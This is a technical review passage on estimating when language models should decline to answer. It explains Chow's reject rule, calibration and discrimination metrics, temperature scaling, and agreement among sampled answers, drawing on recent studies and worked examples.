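# Confidence Estimation for Language Model Refusals: Which Evidence Signals Carry Calibration

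## When should a language model decline to answer, and how is its confidence judged?

A language model answers a question by predicting one word fragment, or token, after another. This produces a fluent answer whether or not the model's training text contained the relevant fact. Developers therefore often add a step that estimates the probability that the answer is correct. If the estimate is too low, the system withholds the answer, replies "I don't know" or passes the question to a person. Researchers call this refusal, abstention or selective prediction.

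In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models "What does PGGB stand for?" (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined. A usable confidence estimate would have been low for each answer, so the system could have withheld all three.

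The PGGB question has an answer that anyone can check, and a better-informed model would be right to give it. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term epistemic abstention for refusals in this situation, where the model's candidate answer has too little support to be stated as fact. In a safety refusal, by contrast, the model declines because the request is harmful, however likely it is to answer correctly. *AbstentionBench* (2025) covers a third kind, collecting many questions that even a perfectly informed model should decline because they lack necessary evidence, rest on a false assumption or have no agreed answer. Models from 2025 and earlier ranged on that benchmark from near-perfect on one dataset to catching almost none of the unanswerable questions on another, so success at one kind of refusal is poor evidence of success at another. Higher accuracy also did not reliably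 bring better refusals.

### Chow's rule

How low a probability is too low depends on what mistakes cost. C. K. Chow worked out the optimal policy for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and a refusal costs $c$, somewhere between 0 and 1. If the answer is right with probability $p$, answering costs $1-p$ on average and refusing costs $c$. Answering is cheaper when $1-p < c$, which gives the rule:

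$$\text{answer if } p > 1 - c, \text{ otherwise refuse.}$$

With a refusal penalty of 0.2, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.8. All values above the threshold lead to the same decision, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes for 0.88 and 0.96.

Kalai and colleagues express the same rule as an exam score. A right answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer loses $L$ points, so guessing raises the expected score only when $p$ exceeds $t = L/(1+L)$. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Most popular benchmarks set the penalty at zero, which makes the threshold zero too, so a model can gain points by guessing but never lose them.

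The harm a wrong answer does depends on how the answer is used, so an estimate of that harm has to come from outside the model. An invented acronym does little damage, whereas an overestimate of an elevator's load limit may kill someone. Zong and colleagues describe an injured person who asks how long they have to file a legal complaint. A confident answer of "a year" could lose them the claim if it is wrong.

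Where nobody can put a price on refusing, the developer can fix a tolerable error rate and answer as many questions as possible within it, or fix the share of questions to answer and make as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both of these lead to the same strategy as Chow's cost-based formulation: order the questions by their probability of error and cut the list at a threshold. There is an important practical difference, though. Chow's threshold is known in advance, so the confidence values have to be accurate as probabilities. A developer who aims at an error rate or a share of questions finds the threshold from labelled data, and for that a score need only put the questions in the right order. (Whether such a threshold holds its error rate on new questions is a problem of its own.)

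Chow assumed that the true probabilities were available. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that his rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and a language model supplies only estimates. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method that trains the model to answer or refuse according to a confidence target stated in the prompt, with no external rule. Such training does not remove the difficulty, because the model must still judge, in effect, whether its confidence is above or below the target.

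### What a threshold does to the answers

Let $p_i$ be the confidence attached to the answer to question $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A system that answers only when $p_i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ has a coverage, the share of the $n$ questions it answers, and a selective risk, the share of wrong answers among those:

$$\phi(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[p_i > \tau], \qquad R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i (1-z_i)\,\mathbf{1}[p_i > \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[p_i > \tau]}.$$

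Selective accuracy is $1 - R(\tau)$. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right, 76.8% wrong and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and left 63.2% unanswered. o4-mini had higher overall accuracy, but its selective accuracy was about 21% at 97% coverage, compared with about 43% at 37% coverage for GPT-5-mini. When both models were prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right, only about six points more, so most of the answers it had withheld would have been wrong.

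Selective risk is also misleading on its own, because a system can lower it by refusing nearly everything. Zong and colleagues told models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts. For GPT-5 mini, the share of given answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 22%, but coverage fell to 29%, and the model gave fewer than half of the answers it could have got right. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, answered 0.2% of the questions. The researchers then forced a best guess after every refusal and subtracted the refusal rate when the guess was right from the refusal rate when it was wrong. The difference is 1 if the model refuses exactly the questions it would get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to correctness. Under this instruction, it was 0.345 for GPT-5 mini and 0.006 for Llama.

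A single threshold gives a single pair of coverage and risk. Moving the threshold through its whole range traces the risk-coverage curve, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits to work by El-Yaniv and colleagues in 2010. The area under it is the AURC:

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \int_0^1 R(\phi)\,d\phi.$$

On a finite test set, this is the average of the selective risks for the most confident answer, the top two, the top three and so on. Lower is better. Refusing in random order keeps the risk at the overall error rate at every level of coverage, and *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses that constant risk as its baseline.

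AURC gives much more weight to errors made with high confidence. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives an equivalent formula in which each error counts $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of answers with lower confidence. An error ranked above 99% of the other answers then weighs 4.6, and one in the middle of the ranking weighs 0.69. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that a few confident failures can dominate the result, and proposes a variant, AUGRC, that measures wrong answers as a share of all questions instead of only the answered ones. AURC also depends on both accuracy and how well confidence ranks the answers, so a more accurate model can score better with a worse ranking. Comparisons are therefore clearer between systems of equal accuracy.

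### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated when it matches the frequency of being right: among all answers given confidence 0.7, 70% are correct. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, write this as $\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] = C$, where $C$ is the confidence and $Z$ the outcome. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps between accuracy and mean confidence, with each bin $b$ counting in proportion to its size $n_b$:

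$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

ECE depends somewhat on how the answers are binned. Zollo and colleagues use twelve bins with equal numbers of answers in each, while other researchers use ten or fifteen bins of equal width. A more serious weakness is that ECE measures neither accuracy nor how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has an ECE of zero.

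Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. AUROC measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}}).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how answers are ranked by confidence, so halving every confidence value would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration. AUROC and the risk-coverage curve are closely related. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proved that, between two models of equal accuracy, one has the better ROC curve throughout exactly when it has the better risk-coverage curve throughout.

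The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - z_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts. Group the answers by confidence value, let $p_k$ be the confidence in group $k$, $\bar z_k$ the accuracy in that group and $\bar z$ the accuracy overall. Then

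$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k - \bar z_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar z_k - \bar z)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar z(1-\bar z)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability is a squared calibration error, so smaller is better despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right, so confidence estimates can't change it.

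### Two systems with the same answers

Suppose two systems give the same ten answers, of which six are right. System A assigns a confidence of 0.60 to every answer. System B assigns 0.99 to the six right answers and 0.85 to the four wrong ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (ten equal-width bins) | 0 | 0.35 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.29 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.24 |
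| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| AURC | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Selective accuracy at 60% coverage | 60% on average | 100% |
| Total cost, refusal cost 0.2, threshold 0.80 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Total cost, refusal cost 0.2, threshold 0.90 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

A scores better than B on both ECE and the Brier score, but its confidence doesn't help it choose which questions to refuse. A gives every answer the same confidence, so it can only answer everything, answer nothing or pick at random, and none of these raises its expected accuracy. B's confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, so any threshold between 0.85 and 0.99 removes all four errors.

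The two cost rows show why calibration still matters. At a refusal cost of 0.2, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 0.80. A refuses all ten questions, for a total cost of 2.0. B answers all ten, because even its wrong answers have confidence 0.85, and its four errors bring its cost to 4.0. Treating B's confidence values as probabilities therefore leads to a worse result than using A, even though B ranks its answers perfectly. Using labelled examples to set B's threshold at 0.90 would reduce its cost to 0.8. Refitting B's confidence values on such examples could also repair its calibration, but no rescaling could give A a ranking, because A has the same confidence in every answer.

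Real confidence signals show the same split in a milder form. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares signals from small Qwen2.5 models on 842 factual and mathematical questions, of which the models got 28% right. Confidence that the models stated in words had an ECE of 0.037 after rescaling. Agreement among ten sampled answers had a worse ECE, 0.070, but twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The stated confidence had a low ECE largely because it clustered near the overall accuracy, much as system A's does. It never rose above 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, so Chow's rule with a threshold of one half would have refused every question in those nine. The study covers a single model family of at most seven billion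 parameters, and larger models may behave differently. Still, it is enough to show that a low ECE alone is a weak reason to choose any signal.

### Where the confidence can come from

Systems draw their confidence from four families of signals:

- **The model's own probabilities** include the numbers it assigns to the tokens of its answer and, more loosely, the confidence it states when asked or that a small classifier reads from its internal activations.
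- **Answer dispersion** is how far the answers differ in meaning when the model answers the same question several times.
- **Retrieval support** is how far documents found by a search contain, entail or contradict the answer.
- **Verifier judgements** come from a program or a second model that checks the finished answer.

For the PGGB question, the signals might be a low probability on the word "Polynomial", a different expansion of the acronym on each attempt, a software manual that spells it out, and a checker that rejects the guess. Systems that combine these signals have to establish which ones bring the confidence closer to the true frequency of correct answers, as B needs, and which ones separate right answers from wrong ones, as A needs.

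## What do a model's own probabilities tell, and what can temperature scaling repair?

Before each token of an answer, a language model gives every entry in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$ into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

The model already computes these probabilities as it generates text, so using them takes no extra computation. But they measure how likely the next piece of text is, while a refusal system needs the probability that a claim is true. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question asking whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in Shakespeare. "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" are the same correct answer, but the model splits its probability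 between them, so each wording gets a lower probability than the meaning they share.

### From many token probabilities to one score

An answer of $n$ tokens comes with $n$ probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and the developer has to reduce them to one number. Multiplying them, or equivalently summing their logarithms, gives the probability of the exact wording. This product shrinks with every added token, which makes long answers look doubtful merely because they are long. The usual correction is to average the logarithms and convert back, which gives the geometric mean:

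$$p_{\text{mean}} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p_t\Bigr).$$

A geometric mean can hide one very unlikely token among many safe ones, and that token may be the date or surname that makes the answer wrong. Taking the minimum probability avoids this, at the price of reacting just as strongly to an unusual but harmless choice of word. The three scores can rank the same answers in three different orders, as these invented cases show:

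| Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eight tokens at 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.20 |

If a system refused one of these three answers, it would refuse the third under the product or the minimum, and the first under the geometric mean.

Entropy uses the whole distribution at each position, including the tokens that the model did not choose:

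$$H_t = -\sum_v p_{t,v} \ln p_{t,v}.$$

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible tokens. If the chosen token has probability 0.5 and one other token has the rest, the entropy is 0.69. If the rest is instead split among fifty tokens at 0.01 each, the model has no definite alternative and the entropy is 2.65. Developers average the entropy over the answer or take its highest value, and treat high entropy as low confidence.

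Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these decisions, because the answer is a single letter or digit with a single probability. Many experiments use them for that reason, but their results may not apply to free-text answers.

### Asking the model for a number

The alternative is to have the model state its confidence. Zong and colleagues ask for a decimal between 0 and 1 alongside the answer. If the model replies "I don't know", it must still give a best guess and a confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ask for confidence in a separate step. They show the model the question, the options and its earlier answer, and have it choose one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale.

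Stated confidence has a large practical advantage because it needs only a text interface. Zong and colleagues had no access to token probabilities for GPT-5 mini or Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite when they compared refusal methods, so they could test token scores only on Llama-3-8B, which they ran themselves.

The confidence that models state often barely varies. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%, while median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both benchmarks. The larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy rose towards a confidence level that hardly changed.

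### How the two signals compare

Zong and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's stated confidence and the geometric mean of its token probabilities performed similarly on PopQA's questions about obscure facts, about 62% of which the model got wrong. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.38 and a Brier score of 0.34, compared with 0.42 and 0.36 for token probabilities. The two signals overlapped only partly, with a correlation of about 0.54. Rewording the prompt or changing the number format made little difference on these questions.

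The same researchers compared stated confidence with the probability of the chosen letter on 7,870 multiple-choice questions from nine subjects. Neither signal was better in every subject. Token probability had a much lower ECE in engineering (roughly 0.32 against 0.48), stated confidence was somewhat better in psychology, and most other gaps were small. The law figures also favour token probability, but they are inconsistent with each other. For one prompt, the error rate is 61%, the Brier score is 0.559 and the ECE is 0.231. By Murphy's formula, the reliability part of that Brier score must be at least 0.32, and the ECE cannot be that far below it if both describe the same answers.

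For Llama-3-8B on PopQA, token probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence but worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Their ECE was 0.443, against 0.533 for stated confidence. But when Zong and colleagues kept the most confident 44.7% of answers, 60.5% were wrong when selected by token probability and 57.1% when selected by stated confidence. The comparison is slightly unfair because different prompts produced the two sets of answers.

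Kumaran and colleagues ran a cleaner test because they measured both of each model's signals on the same answers. They turned SimpleQA into a four-option quiz, then used 1,000 questions to fit a temperature for the token probabilities (explained below) and another 1,000 for the experiment.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, raw token | ECE, token after temperature scaling | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
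|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.388 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

Choosing between the raw signals by ECE alone would favor stated confidence over token probabilities in three of the four models, even though stated confidence ranked answers less well in all three. Its calibration was also easy to repair. Fitting a non-decreasing step function that maps each confidence class to its observed accuracy lowered the ECE of stated confidence to between 0.001 and 0.032, below that of the scaled token probabilities in every model. But such a function cannot move a right answer above a wrong one that previously outranked it, so the gap in discrimination remained.

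(The paper's main text gives GPT-4o's token probabilities an AUROC of 0.90, far above the 0.746 in its supplementary table. The table states that its figures come from the 1,000 experimental questions, which makes them the safer ones to use.)

### Do models act on their confidence?

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models already refuse when their confidence is low, in which case a separate threshold would add little. They gave models the same quiz a second time with a fifth option, to abstain. Token confidence from the first round predicted which questions each model would abstain on far better than question difficulty or topic did. The researchers also added or subtracted a pattern of activity inside Gemma that distinguishes its high-confidence questions from its low-confidence ones. The abstention rate went from 66.5% at the low-confidence extreme to 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme,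 which shows that confidence influences refusal.

The resulting refusals were still poor. GPT-4o got 63.7% of questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it declined 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. If its underlying choices stayed the same, it would have got about 60% of the refused questions right. One likely reason is that stated confidence also predicted abstention, even after accounting for token confidence, although it predicted correctness less well. The prompt also matters because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, when all of them had one.

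I-CALM, a prompting method from Zong and colleagues, is meant to improve a model's decision to answer or abstain by stating a payoff for each outcome. In the standard version, the model earns 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also requests a stated confidence and includes five principles about truthfulness and evidence. A model that maximised its expected score would answer when its confidence $p$ satisfied $p - (1-p) > 0.4$, or $p > 0.7$.

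Zong and colleagues compared the I-CALM prompt with thresholding stated confidence at the same coverage, and measured how much more often each method refused wrong answers than right ones. I-CALM did 28.7% better on average, but it did 8% worse with GPT-5 mini, 16% better with Gemini and 78% better with Llama. Asking for the confidence number was important, because without it GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25% and its refusals were less well targeted at wrong answers.

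However, the payoffs did not work as a decision rule. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer to 100 points raises the confidence at which answering is rational from 0.7 to 0.994, yet GPT-5 mini still gave 91% of the right answers it was capable of, compared with 90% before. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, the best policy was to refuse every question, but the model still gave 68% of the right answers it was capable of. For an application with a known penalty for errors, it is safer to extract a confidence value and apply Chow's threshold outside the model.

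### What temperature scaling does

Raw token probabilities are usually too high to use with Chow's threshold, and temperature scaling is the simplest repair. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues introduced it for neural-network classifiers in *On calibration of modern neural networks* (2017). It divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_v(T) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}.$$

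Values of $T$ above 1 flatten the distribution, and values below 1 sharpen it. The most likely token stays the most likely.

The temperature comes from a calibration set. The standard choice is the value that gives the correct outcomes $y_i$ the highest probability, or equivalently the lowest negative log-likelihood:

$$T^* = \arg\min_T \; -\sum_i \ln p_{y_i}(T).$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that at $T^*$, the average logit of the correct outcomes equals the average logit that the rescaled probabilities predict. An overconfident model predicts a higher average logit than the correct outcomes have, so the fit raises $T$ until the two averages match.

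Some researchers, including Kumaran and colleagues, instead choose the temperature that minimises ECE. Kumaran and colleagues obtain temperatures of 4.1 for GPT-4o, 4.9 for Qwen, 5.1 for Gemma and 29.3 for DeepSeek, whose raw probabilities were therefore almost useless as stated. Minimising ECE targets calibration directly, but the result depends on the choice of bins. Log-likelihood needs no bins, and it also penalises confidence scores that don't distinguish between cases.

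"Temperature" can refer to three separate operations in a question-answering system, with different effects:

- **Rescaling the token scores of a finished answer.** The text stays the same, and the system recomputes its token probabilities with $z/T$. The confidence changes, and so may the ranking of answers.
- **Sampling at a temperature.** The model draws its tokens from the rescaled distribution. This changes which answers it gives, how often they agree and possibly how many are right.
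- **Rescaling a final score.** The system already has one confidence $c$ per answer, converts it to log-odds, divides by $T$ and converts back: $\hat c = \sigma(\ln\frac{c}{1-c}/T)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Only the reported number changes.

### Why rescaling a final score cannot improve its ranking

The last operation is a strictly increasing function of $c$: a higher confidence before rescaling is still higher afterwards. Shen proves that no function of this kind can affect how well confidence selects answers. The argument is short. Let $g$ be strictly increasing, let answer $i$ have confidence $p_i$, and take any threshold $\tau$. Then

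$$p_i > \tau \iff g(p_i) > g(\tau).$$

The threshold $\tau$ on the old scale therefore keeps the same answers as $g(\tau)$ on the new one. Conversely, for any threshold on the new scale, some threshold on the old scale keeps the same answers, because their order has not changed. Coverage and selective accuracy depend only on which answers the system keeps, so rescaling does not change which pairs of the two are achievable, and the risk-coverage curve and AURC stay the same. AUROC also stays the same, because $g$ preserves the order and ties among answers.

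A mapping that isn't strictly increasing, such as a step function or coarse rounding, can give different answers the same confidence, so a threshold can no longer separate them. Shen found that a fitted step function reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about five.

Temperature scaling does change which answers a fixed threshold accepts. System B in the earlier example gave its right answers 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.85, so Chow's threshold of 0.80 accepted them all, at a cost of 4.0. Rescaling with $T = 2$ turns these values into 0.91 and 0.70, so the same threshold rejects all four wrong answers and the cost falls to 0.8.

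### When temperature does change the ranking

The proof covers a function of one number. Token probabilities depend on a whole set of logits, and two answers with the same top probability can have very different rivals behind it. If the rivals lie $d_1, d_2, \dots$ points below the top logit, the top probability is

$$p(T) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-d_j/T}}.$$

Suppose answer A has one rival 2 points below its top score, and answer B has three rivals 3.5 points below.

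| Temperature | Answer A | Answer B | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.917 | B |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.657 | A |
| 5 | 0.599 | 0.402 | A |

At temperature 1, B's three rivals are so far behind that their number hardly matters. A higher temperature shrinks the distances, so their number matters more, and the order of A and B switches at $T = 1.5/\ln 3 \approx 1.37$. A fitted temperature above this value improves the ranking if only A is right and worsens it if only B is right.

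With exactly two options, the top probability is $\sigma(d/T)$, where $d$ is the gap between their logits and $T$ is the temperature, so changing the temperature cannot change how answers rank by confidence. Kumaran and colleagues report a single AUROC for raw and scaled token probabilities because, they say, temperature cannot alter it. That does not follow for a quiz with four options, although the actual difference may have been small. Free text leaves much more room for reordering, because each position has tens of thousands of possible tokens and there are several positions to combine.

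### One temperature for a whole distribution of answers

Lamb and colleagues tested temperature scaling on free-text answers, where the temperature rescales the token scores and also affects which answers are sampled. They used three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The models answered questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions from memory, while SQuAD questions came with a passage containing the answer. Each model answered every question ten times, and a second model grouped the answers with the same meaning. Confidence in a meaning depends on how many answers express it, and some versions weight those answers by their token probabilities.

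The researchers compared one fitted temperature with two fixed settings from earlier work, 1.0 and 0.5, and with two more flexible corrections. Adaptive temperature scaling trains an extra network layer to predict a separate temperature for each token position. Their version of Platt scaling gives each vocabulary entry its own multiplier and offset. They fitted all but the fixed settings on about 60,000 questions per dataset and tested on 2,000.

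One fitted temperature generally gave the best combination of calibration and discrimination. Calibration improved most on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where the original models were poorly calibrated. On SQuAD they were well calibrated to begin with, and the gain was mainly in discrimination. The AUROC figures for Qwen show its size. They measure how well the entropy over meanings separates right answers from wrong ones when each meaning's confidence is simply its share of the ten answers:

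| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature 1.0 | 0.766 | 0.693 | 0.569 |
| Fixed temperature 0.5 | 0.834 | 0.749 | 0.666 |
| Platt scaling | 0.839 | 0.746 | 0.665 |
| Adaptive temperature | 0.843 | 0.759 | 0.579 |
| One fitted temperature | 0.853 | 0.769 | 0.780 |

This does not contradict the invariance proof, because a new sampling temperature produces new answers. It does make the comparison harder to interpret, because the methods rank different sets of answers and some sets may be easier to rank. Much of the advantage over temperature 1.0 also requires no fitting. On TriviaQA, choosing 0.5 gains 0.068 and fitting adds 0.019. Fitting makes a large difference over 0.5 only on SQuAD. Another method did better in a few of the Natural Questions comparisons.

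Temperature scaling succeeds despite being the least flexible correction. Lamb and colleagues argue that the more flexible methods lower their training loss by adjusting common filler words, which don't indicate whether the answer is right, and they report evidence of this for adaptive scaling. Their explanation is plausible because the training loss rewards probability on the tokens of reference answers and doesn't depend on whether the model's own answer was correct. Temperature scaling applies one temperature to the whole answer, so it can't adjust filler words separately. It also preserves the order of the tokens at each position, which Platt scaling can change. The experiments cover short factual answers from small models, so a different correction might work better on long answers.

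### How widely can one temperature apply?

Shen tested the simplest case, applying a temperature to stated confidence, with eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The benchmarks were ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Shen shuffled the TruthfulQA options beforehand because the correct one was listed first in all 817 questions. For each combination of model and benchmark, Shen used 200 questions to fit the temperature.

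In 8 of the 22 combinations no temperature worked, for a reason that follows from the formula. A confidence above one half has positive log-odds. Dividing a positive number by any $T$ leaves it positive, so the rescaled confidence stays above one half. If the model is right less than half the time, its average confidence must exceed its accuracy, and

$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\ge\; \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} \;>\; \tfrac{1}{2} - \text{accuracy}.$$

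Qwen2.5-0.5B got 22.4% of TruthfulQA right, so temperature scaling could not bring its ECE below 0.276, and the best temperature reached 0.283. Platt scaling of a single score, $\hat c = \sigma(a \ln\frac{c}{1-c} + b)$, brought the ECE down to 0.060 because its offset $b$ can move confidence below one half. The offset helps here, where only $a$ and $b$ have to be fitted, although it hurt when fitted across a whole vocabulary.

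In the other 14 combinations, Shen varied which models and benchmarks shared a temperature. One global temperature gave a mean ECE of 0.157, a separate temperature for each benchmark gave 0.155, and a separate temperature for each combination of model and benchmark gave 0.072. Shen concludes that knowing the model halves the error, but did not test one temperature per model across both benchmarks, so the experiment cannot show that knowing the model is enough. The fitted values suggest that it isn't, because Qwen2.5-7B needed a temperature of 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, while Gemma3-4B needed 3.24 and 57.8. A refusal threshold carried from one benchmark to the other also failed. A developer will probably need to refit when either the model or the type of question changes.

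Even a well-fitted temperature does not change the confidence ranking of answers, and these models' rankings were weak, with AUROC from 0.468 to 0.655. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of ARC correctly, and Platt scaling gave its stated confidence an ECE of 0.051, which looks respectable, but its AUROC was 0.509. A threshold on that score would discard nearly the same proportion of right answers as wrong ones, and by the invariance proof no strictly increasing rescaling could improve the ranking. To refuse better, the model would need evidence that its stated confidence does not contain.

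## What does disagreement among repeated answers reveal?

A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Most of its answers should agree if it has learned a fact well, and they should vary if it is guessing. Answer dispersion measures this variation and uses it as a confidence score. The method needs neither token probabilities nor a stated confidence, but the system has to generate extra answers to each question.

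### From ten answers to one score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Put the same question to the model several times, often ten, at a sampling temperature above zero.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning.
3. Divide the size of the largest group by the number of answers. The result is the agreement rate, which many papers call self-consistency.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups. The result is the semantic entropy, which Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, credit to Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024).

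If group $k$ contains a share $q_k$ of the answers, then

$$\text{agreement} = \max_k q_k, \qquad H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k.$$

In the second step, Kuhn and colleagues group two answers together if each entails the other. A small language model trained to recognise entailment can judge this. "In 1912" entails "in the 1910s", but not the reverse, so these answers go into separate groups. Without grouping, "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" would count as disagreement. Zollo and colleagues found that the check takes about half a millisecond per pair of answers, at most 3% of the computation needed to generate one answer. For mathematics and multiple choice, the system can compare the final numbers or letters instead.

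Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The agreement rate is 0.7, and the entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}.$$

| Group sizes | Agreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 7, 3 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| Ten different answers | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The three middle rows have the same agreement but different entropies, and the row with the highest entropy may not deserve the lowest confidence. Li, He and colleagues argue in *From Sampling to Cognition* that scattered wrong answers compete less with a right answer than a single frequent wrong answer does. If so, 7, 1, 1, 1 would deserve the most confidence of the three.

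Entropy describes the whole set of answers, while agreement can describe a single answer. If the system's final answer matches the group of two, only 20% of the samples support it, but the entropy is still 0.80. An agreement rate of 0.7 means that the model gave this answer in 70% of its attempts. Neither measure is the probability that the answer is correct, so the developer still needs labelled questions to find out how often such answers are right.

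### How agreement compares with stated confidence

Ghosh and colleagues set five hypotheses, and the criteria for passing each, before running their comparison. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six sets of questions: two from PopQA (popular and obscure facts), SimpleQA, GSM8K (school arithmetic), and two from MATH (easy and hard competition problems). Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set had 500 questions, with 100 reserved for testing.

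They compared three signals. The first was agreement among ten answers sampled at a temperature of 0.8. The second was stated confidence, which the model gave as one of five labels from "CERTAIN" to "NO_IDEA". The third was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations before it starts to answer. The researchers trained the probe to predict whether the sampled answers would disagree. All three signals were available for 842 test questions from ten combinations:

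| Signal | ECE (ten bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

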